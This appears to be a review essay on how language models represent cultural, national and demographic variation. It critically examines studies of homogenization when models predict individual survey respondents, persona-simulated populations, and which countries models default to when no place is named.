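effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ

This is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues, so it is low when one pattern dominates. A spectral gap compares the largest eigenvalue with the second largest. Suppose there are only four countries, and a similarity of 1 means identical answers and 0 means no overlap:

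| Pattern among four countries | Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Gap | Subject with this kind of pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | Large | House numbers |
| Two identical pairs that don't overlap | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | None | Religion |
| Every pair has a similarity of 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.9 | Large | Food |
| No overlap at all | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | None | Currency |

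The method borrows from cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists use when they don't know the right answers in advance. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) describes how they measure agreement among respondents, then estimate the group's shared answer by giving more weight to those who agree most with the rest.

For comparison, the researchers asked 80 people, five from each of 16 world regions, to rank the nine subjects by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. According to MBZUAI, Llama 8B came closest to the human pattern, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter version. Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters scored about the same. The researchers conclude that instruction-tuned models stop improving at around two billion parameters.

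Two comparisons within families are weak evidence for a general plateau, but they count against the idea that larger models reliably do better. The evidence that newer instruction-tuned models do better is harder to interpret. One of the older models, GPT-2, has only 124 million parameters, and its outputs were similar across countries on every subject. It differs from the newer models in size, training text and post-training, so the comparison can't show that instruction tuning caused the improvement.

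No model reproduced the human pattern for food. All except GPT-2 treated food like currency, as if each country's cuisine had nothing in common with any other's. The researchers take this to mean that models have learned national dishes as separate, stereotyped labels and miss the ingredients and cooking styles that neighboring countries share. But the human raters also ranked national dishes near currency, at the country-specific end. The format may also contribute, because if the possible answers are names of dishes, two countries with nearly the same stew under different names would have no overlap.

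Models may make the same mistakes because they learned from similar text. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how Llama, Gemma and Qwen models internally represent 75 countries. The distances between countries in one model correlated with those in another at 0.70 to 0.86. Because the models differ in developer, size and architecture, the study attributes this similarity to how their training text describes countries.

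The ICML researchers also tested whether their measure predicts anything useful. GPT-4o simulated users with the breakfast habits of ten volunteers and asked six models for recipes in 1,200 conversations. The Llama models, which had scored well on the measure, asked better questions about the user and suggested more suitable recipes than Gemma, which does well on tests of cultural facts. Seven of the volunteers rated some of the conversations without knowing which model had produced them. Their ranking of the models was similar to the automated judge's, but they found the recipes repetitive and clichéd. With only six models, the link between the measure and performance could also reflect other differences between Llama and Gemma, such as how readily each asks questions.

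### Knowing facts and reproducing values

These studies measure different abilities. Larger models usually do better on tests of facts. Gemma's score on a test of Danish idioms rose from 12 percent at 2 billion parameters to 74 percent at 9 billion and 80 percent at 27 billion. A model can learn what an idiom means from a single dictionary entry, but to reproduce Danish values it has to estimate how many Danes hold each view and use that estimate even when the prompt doesn't mention Denmark. The ICML test falls in between, since it tests whether a model knows how facts about countries fit together but not what people in those countries believe.

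Newer models that know a great deal about individual countries still portray them as too similar. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates of social norms with survey data. When GPT-5 answered in English about four societies, the standard deviation between societies was 0.47 times that in the survey data. The calculation kept only differences that appeared in both of two runs, so random variation in the answers did not inflate the figure. Asking about all four societies in Brazilian Portuguese gave a ratio of 0.45.

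Training a model on a country's values helps only partly. *PLURAL* (2026) used preference training to adapt models to individual countries, then compared them with the countries' profiles on nine cultural dimensions. Each model moved in the right direction, but the differences between the models preserved only about 18 percent of the variation between the real profiles. If that figure refers to variance, the standard deviation between the adapted models was about 0.42 times that of the real profiles, close to GPT-5's result without this training.

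## Predicting individual survey respondents from their demographics

A model that predicted every country's average answer correctly could still be wrong about most individuals. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models predict individual respondents, and concludes that larger models gain accuracy by replacing each person with a stereotype of their demographic group. The results also fit the less troubling explanation that larger models are better at estimating what a group typically answers.

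### One respondent, three prompts

The researchers drew 1,000 respondents at random from a benchmark based on the World Values Survey and chose 55 questions, five from each of 11 topics. They asked the questions in English to seven post-trained models: two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and GPT-5.1.

Each model answered under three conditions. With no profile, it gave its "general perspective", so its prediction was the same for all 1,000 people. With a profile, it first read the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status. In the dialogue condition, it read a conversation of up to five turns in which the user mentioned such facts while asking for career or investment advice. GPT-5 wrote the user's messages from the respondent's profile.

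To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated the correlation between a model's 55 answers and the respondent's own, then averaged it over all respondents. They also measured how typical the answers were. For each demographic group, they took the median human answer to every question as the group's center, then compared two distances:

homogenization rate = share of respondents for whom d(model, center) < d(respondent, center)

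A rate of 80 percent means that for 80 percent of respondents, the model's answers were more typical of the group than the respondent's own. When the researchers replaced the model with another member of the group, the rate was about 50 percent, as it must be, because either of two people picked at random from a group is equally likely to be the more typical one.

The researchers used a permutation test to check whether the rate depends on the real groups. They shuffled the group labels among respondents 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. For all six attributes, five of the seven models had a higher rate with the real labels than with at least 95 percent of the shuffled ones. Their answers therefore fit a person's actual group better than a random one, which shows that these models respond to demographics, as a steerable model should. However, an accurate predictor of group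 averages could pass the same test.

### The larger models

| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no profile | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.599 | 0.558 | 0.584 |
| Accuracy, profile | 0.494 | 0.605 | 0.550 | 0.617 | 0.613 |
| Homogenization, profile | 28.0% | 55.3% | 69.4% | 83.2% | 80.8% |
| Homogenization, dialogue | 19.5% | 43.8% | 46.7% | 71.7% | 32.4% |
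| Spread within groups, profile (people = 1) | 0.581 | 0.749 | 0.485 | 0.565 | 0.554 |
| Differences between groups, profile (people = 1) | 0.521 | 1.033 | 1.397 | 1.457 | 0.951 |

In both families, the larger model was more accurate with a demographic profile, less accurate without one, and more homogenized. The profile lowered the accuracy of both small models and raised that of both large ones, which suggests that steerability grew with size. However, more than half of the change in the profile's effect for Llama comes from the larger model being less accurate without a profile.

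The prompt without a profile asks for the model's own perspective and doesn't mention survey respondents, so a low score shows only that the model's answers differ from theirs. Zhong and colleagues interpret the fall in scores as a loss of cultural understanding, but the larger Llama predicted respondents' answers much better once it had a profile.

The claim about scaling rests on these two pairs of models, which moved differently relative to the 50 percent human baseline. Llama moved closer to it with size, from 22 points below to 5 above, while Qwen moved further away, from 19 points above to 33 above. The small Llama's low rate doesn't show that its answers reflected individual differences, since erratic answers are also far from a group's center.

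The other measures also give mixed evidence of growing homogenization. The average pull toward the center grew stronger with size in Llama but slightly weaker in Qwen. In both families, the larger model's answers varied more within groups, though still less than people's. This may be because larger models respond more to the rest of the profile. Two people in the same age group can have different jobs and educations, so a model can predict different answers for them without representing any disagreement among people with identical profiles.

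### Why a good guess looks like a stereotype

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the example of two 67-year-old white women with the same profile, one of whom consumes 800 kilocalories and the other 2,200. A model given only the profile can't distinguish them. If it makes a single prediction for both, it minimizes its squared error by predicting the average for such women.

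Suppose five people in group X answer 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and five people in group Y answer 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The averages are 5 and 7. The table compares four ways of predicting each person's answer. The last column assumes a long survey in which each question's answers follow this pattern, independently of the other questions.

| Prediction | Average squared error | Standard deviation within each group | Homogenization rate |
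|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for everyone | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| The group's average | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| A random answer from the group | 8 | 2 | 50% |
| The person's own answer | 0 | 2 | 0% |

A model that knows only a person's group minimizes squared error by predicting the group's average, which gives a homogenization rate of 100 percent. Drawing a random answer from the group for each person reproduces the group's disagreement but doubles the squared error. A model that gives one answer per person can't both minimize error and reproduce disagreement, so a high rate may just mean that it is making its best guess. Predicting 6 for everyone also gives a rate of 100 percent, so the rate doesn't show whether the model knows how the groups differ.

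Typical answers also score well on the accuracy measure. If any two members of a large group correlate at 0.36 across the questions, each member correlates at √0.36, or 0.6, with the group's average. A model that gave the average answers would score 0.6, while one that answered exactly like another real member would score 0.36. Much of what Zhong and colleagues call a paradox, that the most accurate models homogenize most, follows from how they define accuracy and homogenization.

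They argue that pursuing accuracy can't explain the homogenization, because the profile made Qwen 7B less accurate and its rate was still 69.4 percent. But distance and correlation can change independently. If a model's answers move toward the middle of every scale, they get closer to most groups' centers, even if the model becomes worse at predicting which questions get high answers and which get low ones.

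As with Rystrøm and colleagues' correlations across topics, a model can score well by predicting only which questions get high answers from most people. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) point out in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that even the same prediction for everyone can score well. For example, Qwen 7B with no profile gave all 1,000 respondents the same answers and scored 0.599, only 0.018 below the best result with a profile.

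Differences between the answer scales may raise the scores further. Some questions run from 1 to 4 and others from 1 to 10, and the accuracy formula includes no rescaling. If half the questions were of each kind and the answers kept their original numbers, the answers of two people who responded at random would correlate at about 0.32.

### Exaggerated differences and missing disagreement

Unlike a good group predictor, a stereotyping model exaggerates the differences between groups. In the example, answering 5 for X and 7 for Y would be accurate, while answering 3 and 9 would exaggerate a real difference. By this test, GPT-5.1 did not stereotype on average, since its differences between groups were 0.95 times the human ones, even though its homogenization rate was 80.8 percent. Scaling corrected Llama's underestimate of these differences, while Qwen exaggerated them at both sizes.

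Suchecki and Florès (2026) tested the group-mean explanation directly in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They described 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, using 31 facts about each person, including country, age and 21 ratings of personal values. The models then answered 15 questions about attitudes for each respondent. The researchers also used people's answers to estimate the expected answer for each profile.

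The models' answers correlated with this expected answer at 0.59 and 0.55, while the real respondents' answers correlated with it at 0.44. The models' answers correlated with the matching respondent's at only 0.28 and 0.26. The models therefore answered more like a typical person with the profile than like the actual person, as the group-mean explanation predicts.

But the models also exaggerated the differences between demographic profiles. The profile accounted for 19% of the variance in people's answers, so a model that always gave the expected answer for each profile would produce about that much variance between profiles. Gemini produced 62% and GPT-5-mini 47%. On whether children should learn obedience, each model's answers varied more between profiles than real people's answers varied in total.

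The models' answers also depended on different facts about the person than people's own answers did. Country accounted for 32 percent of the predictable variation in people's answers, but 14 percent in Gemini's and 9 percent in GPT-5-mini's. Country best predicted people's support for reducing income differences, while GPT-5-mini relied mostly on whether the person valued equal treatment, which sounds more closely related to the question. Adding details to a persona can therefore make a model rely less on country.

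The other test is to give the model the same profile several times, because a model that represents disagreement should vary its answers. Suchecki and Florès gave GPT-5-mini 1,000 of the profiles three times each. The variation between runs was only 12 percent of the variation among people that the profile left unexplained. The model may not represent how much people disagree, or it may represent this but be unable to sample accordingly.

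That study did not include a larger or smaller version of either model. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested models including two sizes of Llama on World Values Survey questions from 63 countries, using profiles that included the respondent's country. They compared each model with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with similar demographics.

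| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers predicted correctly | 17.9% | 24.9% | 38.8% |
| Average error in scale points | 2.05 | 1.83 | 1.74 |
| Excess influence of demographics | 0.030 | 0.136 | – |

The last row shows how much more of the variation a demographic attribute explains in the model's answers than in people's (the median over questions and attributes). The larger Llama predicted people better and exaggerated the influence of demographics more, so accuracy and stereotyping can increase together. If the larger Llama were only a good predictor of groups, it would come closer to the lookup table's 38.8 percent.

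The small sample inflates the figures in the last row. Chen and colleagues tested the models on only about 90 respondents per question but calculated the human figures from the full survey, and groups in a small sample differ more by chance. The inflation affects both model sizes, so it probably doesn't explain the increase. The two models also come from different releases, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, so size may not be the only cause.

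### A hundred answers from the same group

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared repeated answers from language models with answers from real people, which Zhong and colleagues did not do. Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 participants in the United States and covered 16 identities, such as Black women, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision. Participants answered questions in their own words, on topics such as immigration and what life is like for someone with their identity. Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two open models with 7 billion parameters) wrote 100 answers to each question for each identity.

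The researchers measured the variety of answers in four ways, covering wording, meaning and how many of five categories the answers fell into. On nearly every measure, for nearly every identity, all four models' answers varied less than people's. 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 usually covered only three of the five categories. When answering as non-binary people, the models often produced complaints that others ignore their pronouns, while real participants pointed out that non-binary people use different pronouns.

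Sampling GPT-4 more randomly, at a temperature of 1.4, made its wording as varied as people's, but only because it had begun to write nonsense. Its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

These results are stronger evidence of flattening than a high homogenization rate, because a model that samples faithfully from a group should vary as much as the group's members do. Post-training is a more likely cause than the standard training objective, cross-entropy, because all four models had gone through post-training and it reduced variety in other studies. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to cross-entropy, which they say rewards the most likely text. But a model minimizes cross-entropy by giving each answer its true frequency, as Centaur does with participants' choices.

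The study also found stereotyping, which the group-mean explanation doesn't cover because an accurate average of a group would resemble its members. For comparison, the study asked people outside each group to answer as if they belonged to it. When asked what life is like, the models' answers as non-binary people and as people with impaired vision were closer to these imitations than to members' own answers on most measures. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border.

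The study covers American identities and has no controlled comparison of model sizes. However, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that simulated respondents from newer models still agree with each other more than people do. Fine-tuning on an earlier wave of the survey taught the model which questions divide people most, but the model still underestimated how much they disagree.

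### Conversations instead of labels

When Zhong and colleagues replaced the demographic profile with a conversation, the homogenization rate fell in all seven models, from an average of 66.2 percent to 43.8 percent. They suggest that a short list of demographic labels triggers a stereotype, while a conversation gives the model evidence about the individual.

The accuracy scores are evidence against this. GPT-5.1 scored 0.613 with a profile, 0.584 with no information, 0.574 after a conversation about investment and 0.539 after one about careers. DeepSeek-V3 also did worse with a conversation than with no information. These models' answers moved away from the group's center without getting closer to the person's. Qwen 7B was the only model that did better with both kinds of conversation than with a profile, but it did slightly better still with no information.

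The conversations could hardly have helped, because GPT-5 invented everything in them that was not in the respondent's profile, including personal details. In conversations about careers, GPT-5.1's homogenization rate was 80.5 percent after three turns and 23.6 percent after five, although the first three turns already contained 88 percent of the demographic words. The extra turns may have distracted the model from the respondent's background.

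The researchers checked the result on real users with 80 conversations from PRISM, a collection of chats between people and chatbots. Three of four models again moved away from the groups' centers. But this check measured only distance from the centers, so it can't show whether the answers got closer to those users' own views.

In another test, the researchers added statements to each profile based on the respondent's real survey answers, such as that the person strongly values family. GPT-5.1's homogenization rate rose from 81.4 to 93.3 percent. The researchers suggest that such statements act as further clues to the person's group. But a model given more information about someone may still make cautious predictions that are closer to the group's center than the person's real answers are, so the rise doesn't show that the model ignored the individual.

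Studies of "digital twins", which simulate a particular person from extensive records, show how much information about that person helps in predicting their answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins' answers correlated with their human counterparts' at only 0.20 on average. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that accuracy in that study was 0.734 with an empty persona, 0.746 with demographics and 0.748 with the full record.

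These scores are close together partly because the average answer to each question is already a good prediction. Ahn and colleagues subtracted that average from the same study's data and measured how well the model predicted the remaining variation. The model explained 0.1 percent of it with an empty persona, 2.2 percent with demographics and 4.4 percent with the full record, so even with the full record it missed nearly all the differences between people.

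Fine-tuning the model on participants' earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but made it worse at predicting how each person would differ from the average on particular questions. A simulated population can therefore have a realistic amount of disagreement even when the opinions are matched to the wrong people.

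## Simulated populations of detailed personas

Zhong and colleagues used a few demographic facts to describe real respondents. Researchers who build simulated societies often invent people instead, giving them hobbies, political views and medical histories, and expect the added detail to make the population more varied. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation in *The Chameleon's Limit*.

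The personas began as 2,000 random combinations of 26 attributes. Removing 856 that were incomplete or inconsistent left 1,144. Each persona has an age, a gender, one of six countries, a social class, a political ideology, and details such as religion, income and criminal record. The personas also specify the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

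Ten post-trained models answered as every persona. Six are general-purpose: Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, MiniMax-M2 and three sizes of Qwen3. The other four had extra training for role-play. For each persona, every model completed a 44-statement personality questionnaire, judged 131 moral dilemmas and wrote three self-introductions. The researchers had human answers for comparison only on the questionnaire, from 2,058 people in the United States.

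### Three measures of a population

A completed questionnaire is a list of 44 numbers from 1 to 5, so it can be treated as a point in a 44-dimensional space, where people who answer alike are close together. Xiao and colleagues compare the points for the 1,144 personas with those for real people in three ways.

Coverage is the share of real people who have a persona nearby:

coverage = share of people for whom d(person, nearest persona) ≤ d(person, fifth-nearest other person)

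Here d is the distance between two sets of answers. Low coverage means that many of the real people, usually those with unusual answers, resemble no one the model produces.

Uniformity measures whether the personas form clumps. The researchers drop random points into the space and calculate the Hopkins statistic:

H = Σw / (Σw + Σu)

where w is the distance from a random point to the nearest persona and u is the distance from a persona to its nearest neighbor. If the personas are scattered at random, the two distances are similar and H is about 0.5. If they form tight clumps, u is small and H approaches 1. The real people score 0.57.

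Complexity measures how many independent ways neighboring personas differ. On a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbors within reach. On a flat surface it quadruples the number, and in m dimensions it multiplies it by 2^m. The researchers estimate m from the distances r₁ to r_k between a persona and its k nearest neighbors:

m = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k)]

The real people score 14.4. A population whose members differed only in how outgoing they were would score about 1, even if they were spread evenly from very shy to very sociable.

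A model can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, had a complexity of 22.3 and a Hopkins statistic of 0.50, which looks like a rich and evenly spread population. But its coverage was only 0.06, because it mostly ignored the personas and gave erratic answers unlike those of real people. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, covered 71 percent of the real people but had a complexity of only 5.4.

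Even if the personas were a perfect sample of the same population, coverage would be only about 0.89. People make up 64 percent of the combined pool of 2,058 people and 1,144 personas, so about 0.64⁵, or 11 percent, of people would have only other people as their five nearest neighbors and would not count as covered.

### Qwen3 from 4 to 32 billion parameters

The study compares sizes within only one model family, using three Qwen3 models. Persona fidelity is how well a model's answers express the traits in its persona, measured here by the rank correlation between assigned traits and questionnaire scores. The trait gap is the difference between personas assigned a high and a low level of a trait, divided by the standard deviation within those groups.

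| | 4B | 30B | 32B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fidelity | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.94 | – |
| Trait gap (standard deviations) | 4.2 | 7.7 | 13.7 | – |
| Coverage | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Hopkins statistic | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Complexity | 7.3 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 14.4 |
| Answer options used, personality | 2.98 | 3.02 | 3.23 | 3.69 |
| Answer options used, moral dilemmas | 1.20 | 2.01 | 1.83 | – |

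The largest model follows each persona much more closely than the smallest, but the population it simulates is less like the human one in coverage and complexity. Coverage is lowest in the 30-billion-parameter model, so it does not fall steadily with size. That model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token, which makes it hard to rank by size. The three models may also have been post-trained differently.

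Other results make it less clear that variety is lost. Complexity describes small neighborhoods, while the participation ratio measures how many independent directions the whole population varies in. That ratio rose slightly, from 5.5 in the smallest model to 6.2 in the largest, compared with 11.2 for people. Random answers also raise complexity, as they do for MiniMax-M2-Her, so part of its fall from 7.3 to 5.1 between the smallest and largest models could come from the larger model answering more consistently.

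On the moral dilemmas, the larger models' answers varied more across personas. The last two rows of the table give the effective number of answer options, 1 / Σp², where p is the share of personas choosing each option. It is 5 if the personas use all five options equally and 1 if they all agree. The smallest model scored 1.20, and the larger ones scored 2.01 and 1.83. The smallest model also gave the same answer for every persona on 17 of the 131 dilemmas. On the personality test, the larger models varied less, so the apparent effect of size depends on which test is used.

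### Why better role-playing can flatten a population

A model scores higher on fidelity when it keeps high and low personas apart, and the easiest way to do that is to make them opposites. Suppose three people describe themselves as introverted and three as extraverted, and all six take a test of extraversion.

| | Scores of the introverts | Scores of the extraverts | Fidelity | Trait gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
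| Real people | 1.8, 2.6, 3.4 | 2.8, 3.6, 4.4 | 0.68 | 1.25 |
| Model with some variety | 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | 3.5, 4.0, 4.5 | 0.88 | 4 |
| Model with none | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 4.8, 4.8, 4.8 | 1.00 | Infinite |

The real people get the lowest fidelity because one introvert outscores one extravert. The model with no variety gets perfect fidelity, and any disagreement among its introverts would lower it. So when personas specify only "high" or "low", this measure penalizes the variety that a simulated population needs.

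Qwen3's trait gaps fit this pattern. Two averages on a scale from 1 to 5 can't be more than 4 points apart, so with a gap of 13.7 standard deviations, the standard deviation within the groups can be at most 0.29 points. With a gap of 4.2, it can be as high as 0.95. In the largest model, personas with the same assigned trait must therefore answer almost identically.

Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with 2 standard deviations, a difference that personality researchers consider very large. That benchmark is too strict, because the prompt states the trait that the questionnaire then measures. If people were sorted by their own scores on a normally distributed trait, the top and bottom thirds would be 4.1 standard deviations apart. By that standard, the smallest Qwen3 does not exaggerate the gaps, but the largest still does by a wide margin.

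Of the ten models, those with high fidelity also exaggerated traits. All seven with a fidelity above 0.9 had a trait gap above 6. However, high fidelity did not generally come with low coverage. The two models with the lowest fidelity also had the lowest coverage, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had a fidelity of 0.95 and the second-highest coverage. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode left its fidelity and trait gap unchanged.

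### What the assigned country changes

On average, 86 percent of the self-introductions that models wrote for their personas named the persona's country or contained a related word, compared with 25 percent for social class. One persona begins with "Bonjour" and introduces himself as Pierre. The 86 percent figure is probably slightly too high, because the keyword search includes "rio" for Brazil and "usa" for the United States, which also occur inside "serious" and "thousand".

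A persona's country made almost no difference to the moral judgments. After accounting for political ideology and gender, country explained between 0.05 and 0.18 percent of the variation in nine of the models, and 0.53 percent in MiniMax-M2. With 1,144 personas, an attribute with no effect would explain about 0.09 percent by chance. In Qwen3, the share explained by country fell from 0.13 percent in the smallest model to 0.05 percent in the largest.

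The instructions may have caused some of this. They told the model to adopt the persona but also to judge each dilemma as "an impartial, third-person observer", which could reasonably lead it to set the persona's nationality aside. The study also had no human answers for comparison, so it can't show how much nationality should matter for these dilemmas. Still, a simulated Nigerian who mentions Lagos in an introduction may judge a family quarrel exactly as a simulated French person does.

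The human reference also makes conclusions about culture harder to draw, because all the real people live in the United States, while the personas come from India, Brazil, China, France, Nigeria and the United States. A model that accurately reproduced personality differences between these countries could get a lower coverage score as a result.

The invented combinations are also not a sample of any real population. One persona that passed the screening was an accountant with no education. A role-play model refused to play it, citing both the lack of education and the poor fit of high neuroticism and low agreeableness with a stable accounting career, although some real accountants have those traits.

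The study also cannot separate the effects of scaling from those of post-training, since it includes no base models. Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small models, so the results may not apply to the leading proprietary models.

### Extra training for role-play

Three of the general-purpose models can be compared with versions trained further for role-play. The CoSER models were trained on literary characters, and HER-32B was also trained with reinforcement learning.

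| | Coverage | Complexity | Persona fidelity | Trait gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.49 | 6.9 | 0.92 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 0.55 | 6.5 | 0.95 | 15.7 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

In every case, role-play training reduced both the exaggeration of traits and the coverage of real people. HER-32B did best, halving Qwen3-32B's trait gap with little loss of fidelity. CoSER-Llama-8B became less extreme mainly by choosing the middle of the scale for 83.7 percent of its answers. On the moral dilemmas, it used the answer options more evenly than any other model, scoring 4.27 out of 5.

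MiniMax-M2-Her's introductions also varied, but the persona accounted for only 17 percent of the variation in their language. The rest came from differences between attempts at the same persona.

### Adding more attributes

Xiao and colleagues gave every persona the same number of attributes, so they could not test whether detail itself causes the problem. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) started with personas defined only by age and gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time. They averaged each model's internal activations while it answered as each persona, then measured the average distance between personas.

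| | Age and gender only | All five attributes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, base | 4.10 | 3.17 | −23% |
| Qwen3 8B, post-trained | 7.81 | 3.60 | −54% |
| Qwen 72B, base | 9.13 | 5.97 | −35% |
| Qwen 72B, post-trained | 14.38 | 5.90 | −59% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.23 | 5.82 | −29% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, post-trained | 14.19 | 6.43 | −55% |

More detailed personas were closer together in all six models, and the distance between them fell most in the post-trained ones. The researchers conclude that post-training strengthens the collapse, but the distance fell more in those models because it was larger to begin with. With all five attributes, the post-trained models separated the personas about as well as the base models did. Post-training seems to make models respond strongly to a simple label, an advantage that disappears when the persona contains more information.

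The length of the persona descriptions does not explain the contraction on its own. When the researchers expanded the same attributes from 12 tokens to more than 2,000, the distances went up and down without a trend. Pairing education with gender kept opinions relatively close to people's, while combinations that included income or political identity often matched them poorly.

Distances between activations are only indirect evidence about answers, so the behavioral tests matter more. The researchers took pairs of real groups that disagree strongly and checked whether the matching personas differed more when the groups disagreed more. On OpinionQA, the correlation was 0.14 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen base model and −0.12 for its post-trained version. On a set of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, it fell from −0.07 to −0.29. Post-training made almost no difference in Llama, where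 the correlations were already between −0.26 and −0.30.

These correlations may understate how well the models can predict disagreement between groups. The researchers selected pairs that disagreed strongly, which leaves a narrow range of disagreement to predict. They also defined groups by up to four attributes, and the apparent disagreement between such small groups is partly chance.

More detailed personas also did worse at predicting which social media posts from companies would be popular. Personas with only an age and gender were right 61.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.7 percent for detailed customer profiles written by GPT-5.2. But the two groups differ in more than detail, because the customer profiles describe a brand's typical buyers, who are probably more alike than people of all ages and both sexes.

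### The effect of one attribute at a time

A likely reason for the contraction is that each fact has less effect when a persona contains many. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured a trait's effect by changing the trait and recording how the log odds of answer A over answer B shifted. In base models, a trait inserted into a full profile had only 2 to 10 percent of the effect it had alone. For example, if 5 percent of the effect remains, a trait that alone moves the probability of an answer from 50 to 73 percent moves it to only 51 percent. The study can't separate the influence of the other facts from that of the prompt's length or the trait's position.

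Zhou and colleagues combined "United States" or "India" with a personal preference, such as a liking for risk, that was either relevant to the question or not. When the preference was relevant, post-training reduced the country's relative influence in three of six models, increased it in one and had no clear effect in two. All the models in the study have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it provides no evidence on the effect of size.

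The main experiment tested whether measurements of such effects remain useful for new questions, models and prompts. For 57 attributes, the researchers estimated how much post-training had strengthened or weakened each effect, as a multiplier:

effect after training = g × effect in the base model

They fitted the multipliers on 181 questions and predicted the answers to 45 new ones. Separate multipliers for each attribute and type of question clearly beat a single shared one in two of seven model pairs, but the improvement was modest. In OLMo 3, the separate multipliers removed about 8 percent of the squared error. Instruction tuning in that model strengthened most effects but weakened the effect of gender. Preference training with DPO changed all the effects by much more similar proportions.

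The pattern of multipliers from one model was little help in predicting another. In 40 of 42 transfers between models, borrowing the pattern and adjusting only its overall strength worked worse than using a single multiplier for every attribute. It was also better to measure the effects again after rewording the prompt. A persona that works well in one model or prompt therefore needs to be tested again in another.

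Changing the country in the prompt did less harm. For 16 psychological traits, values and emotions, the pattern measured with one of five countries (the United States, Argentina, Germany, Australia and India) improved predictions for others in all five models tested. Training had therefore altered the traits' effects in similar ways whichever country the prompt named. This doesn't show that the effects themselves were the same in each country, or that they matched those in real people.

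Zhou and colleagues separately tested how well models' answers matched people's, using American survey data. The post-trained version of a model always responded more strongly to personas, but in six of eight comparisons it predicted people's answers less well. This was mostly because it was overconfident, a problem SimBench also found in post-trained models. Dividing each model's log odds by a constant fitted to human answers almost eliminated the post-trained version's disadvantage.

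That correction can't change which of two groups a model predicts is more likely to agree with a statement. The models got the direction of such differences right only 57 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two random halves of the human respondents showed the same direction 95 percent of the time.

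## Which countries a model mentions when none is named

Most users never tell a model where they live, so the model has to supply a cultural setting itself. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) studies which settings models supply by asking them about culture without naming a place and counting the countries in their answers.

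The researchers divided culture into 11 areas, such as food, politics and history, and then into 66 topics. GPT-5.1 drafted questions on each topic, and the researchers removed repetitions and accidental references to places. This left 1,320 questions, such as "What sacred texts are studied (in region/place)?", which a model can answer only by picking a place. They put the questions to eight post-trained models from different companies in 24 languages, from English and Chinese to Basque and Assamese, and got 10,560 answers per language. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and several were their developers' cheaper products, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

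GPT-4o mini then listed up to five countries that each answer mentioned or clearly implied. The researchers checked 264 of these judgments by hand in English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque, and 98 percent were correct. They did not check the other 20 languages.

### Local countries first, then Japan and the United States

The models usually chose a country where the language of the prompt is official. This happened in 66 percent of answers on average, with a range of 43 to 78 percent across models. The differences between languages were larger:

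| Language of the prompt | Answers with a country where it is official | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the United States | Different countries per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31% | 2,893 | 2,028 | 157 |
| Russian | 36% | 1,423 | 657 | 146 |
| Chinese | 48% | 2,064 | 1,460 | 142 |
| Korean | 59% | 1,064 | 1,308 | 112 |
| German | 70% | 485 | 237 | 122 |
| Swahili | 78% | 230 | 389 | 89 |
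| Assamese | 83% | 41 | 53 | 41 |

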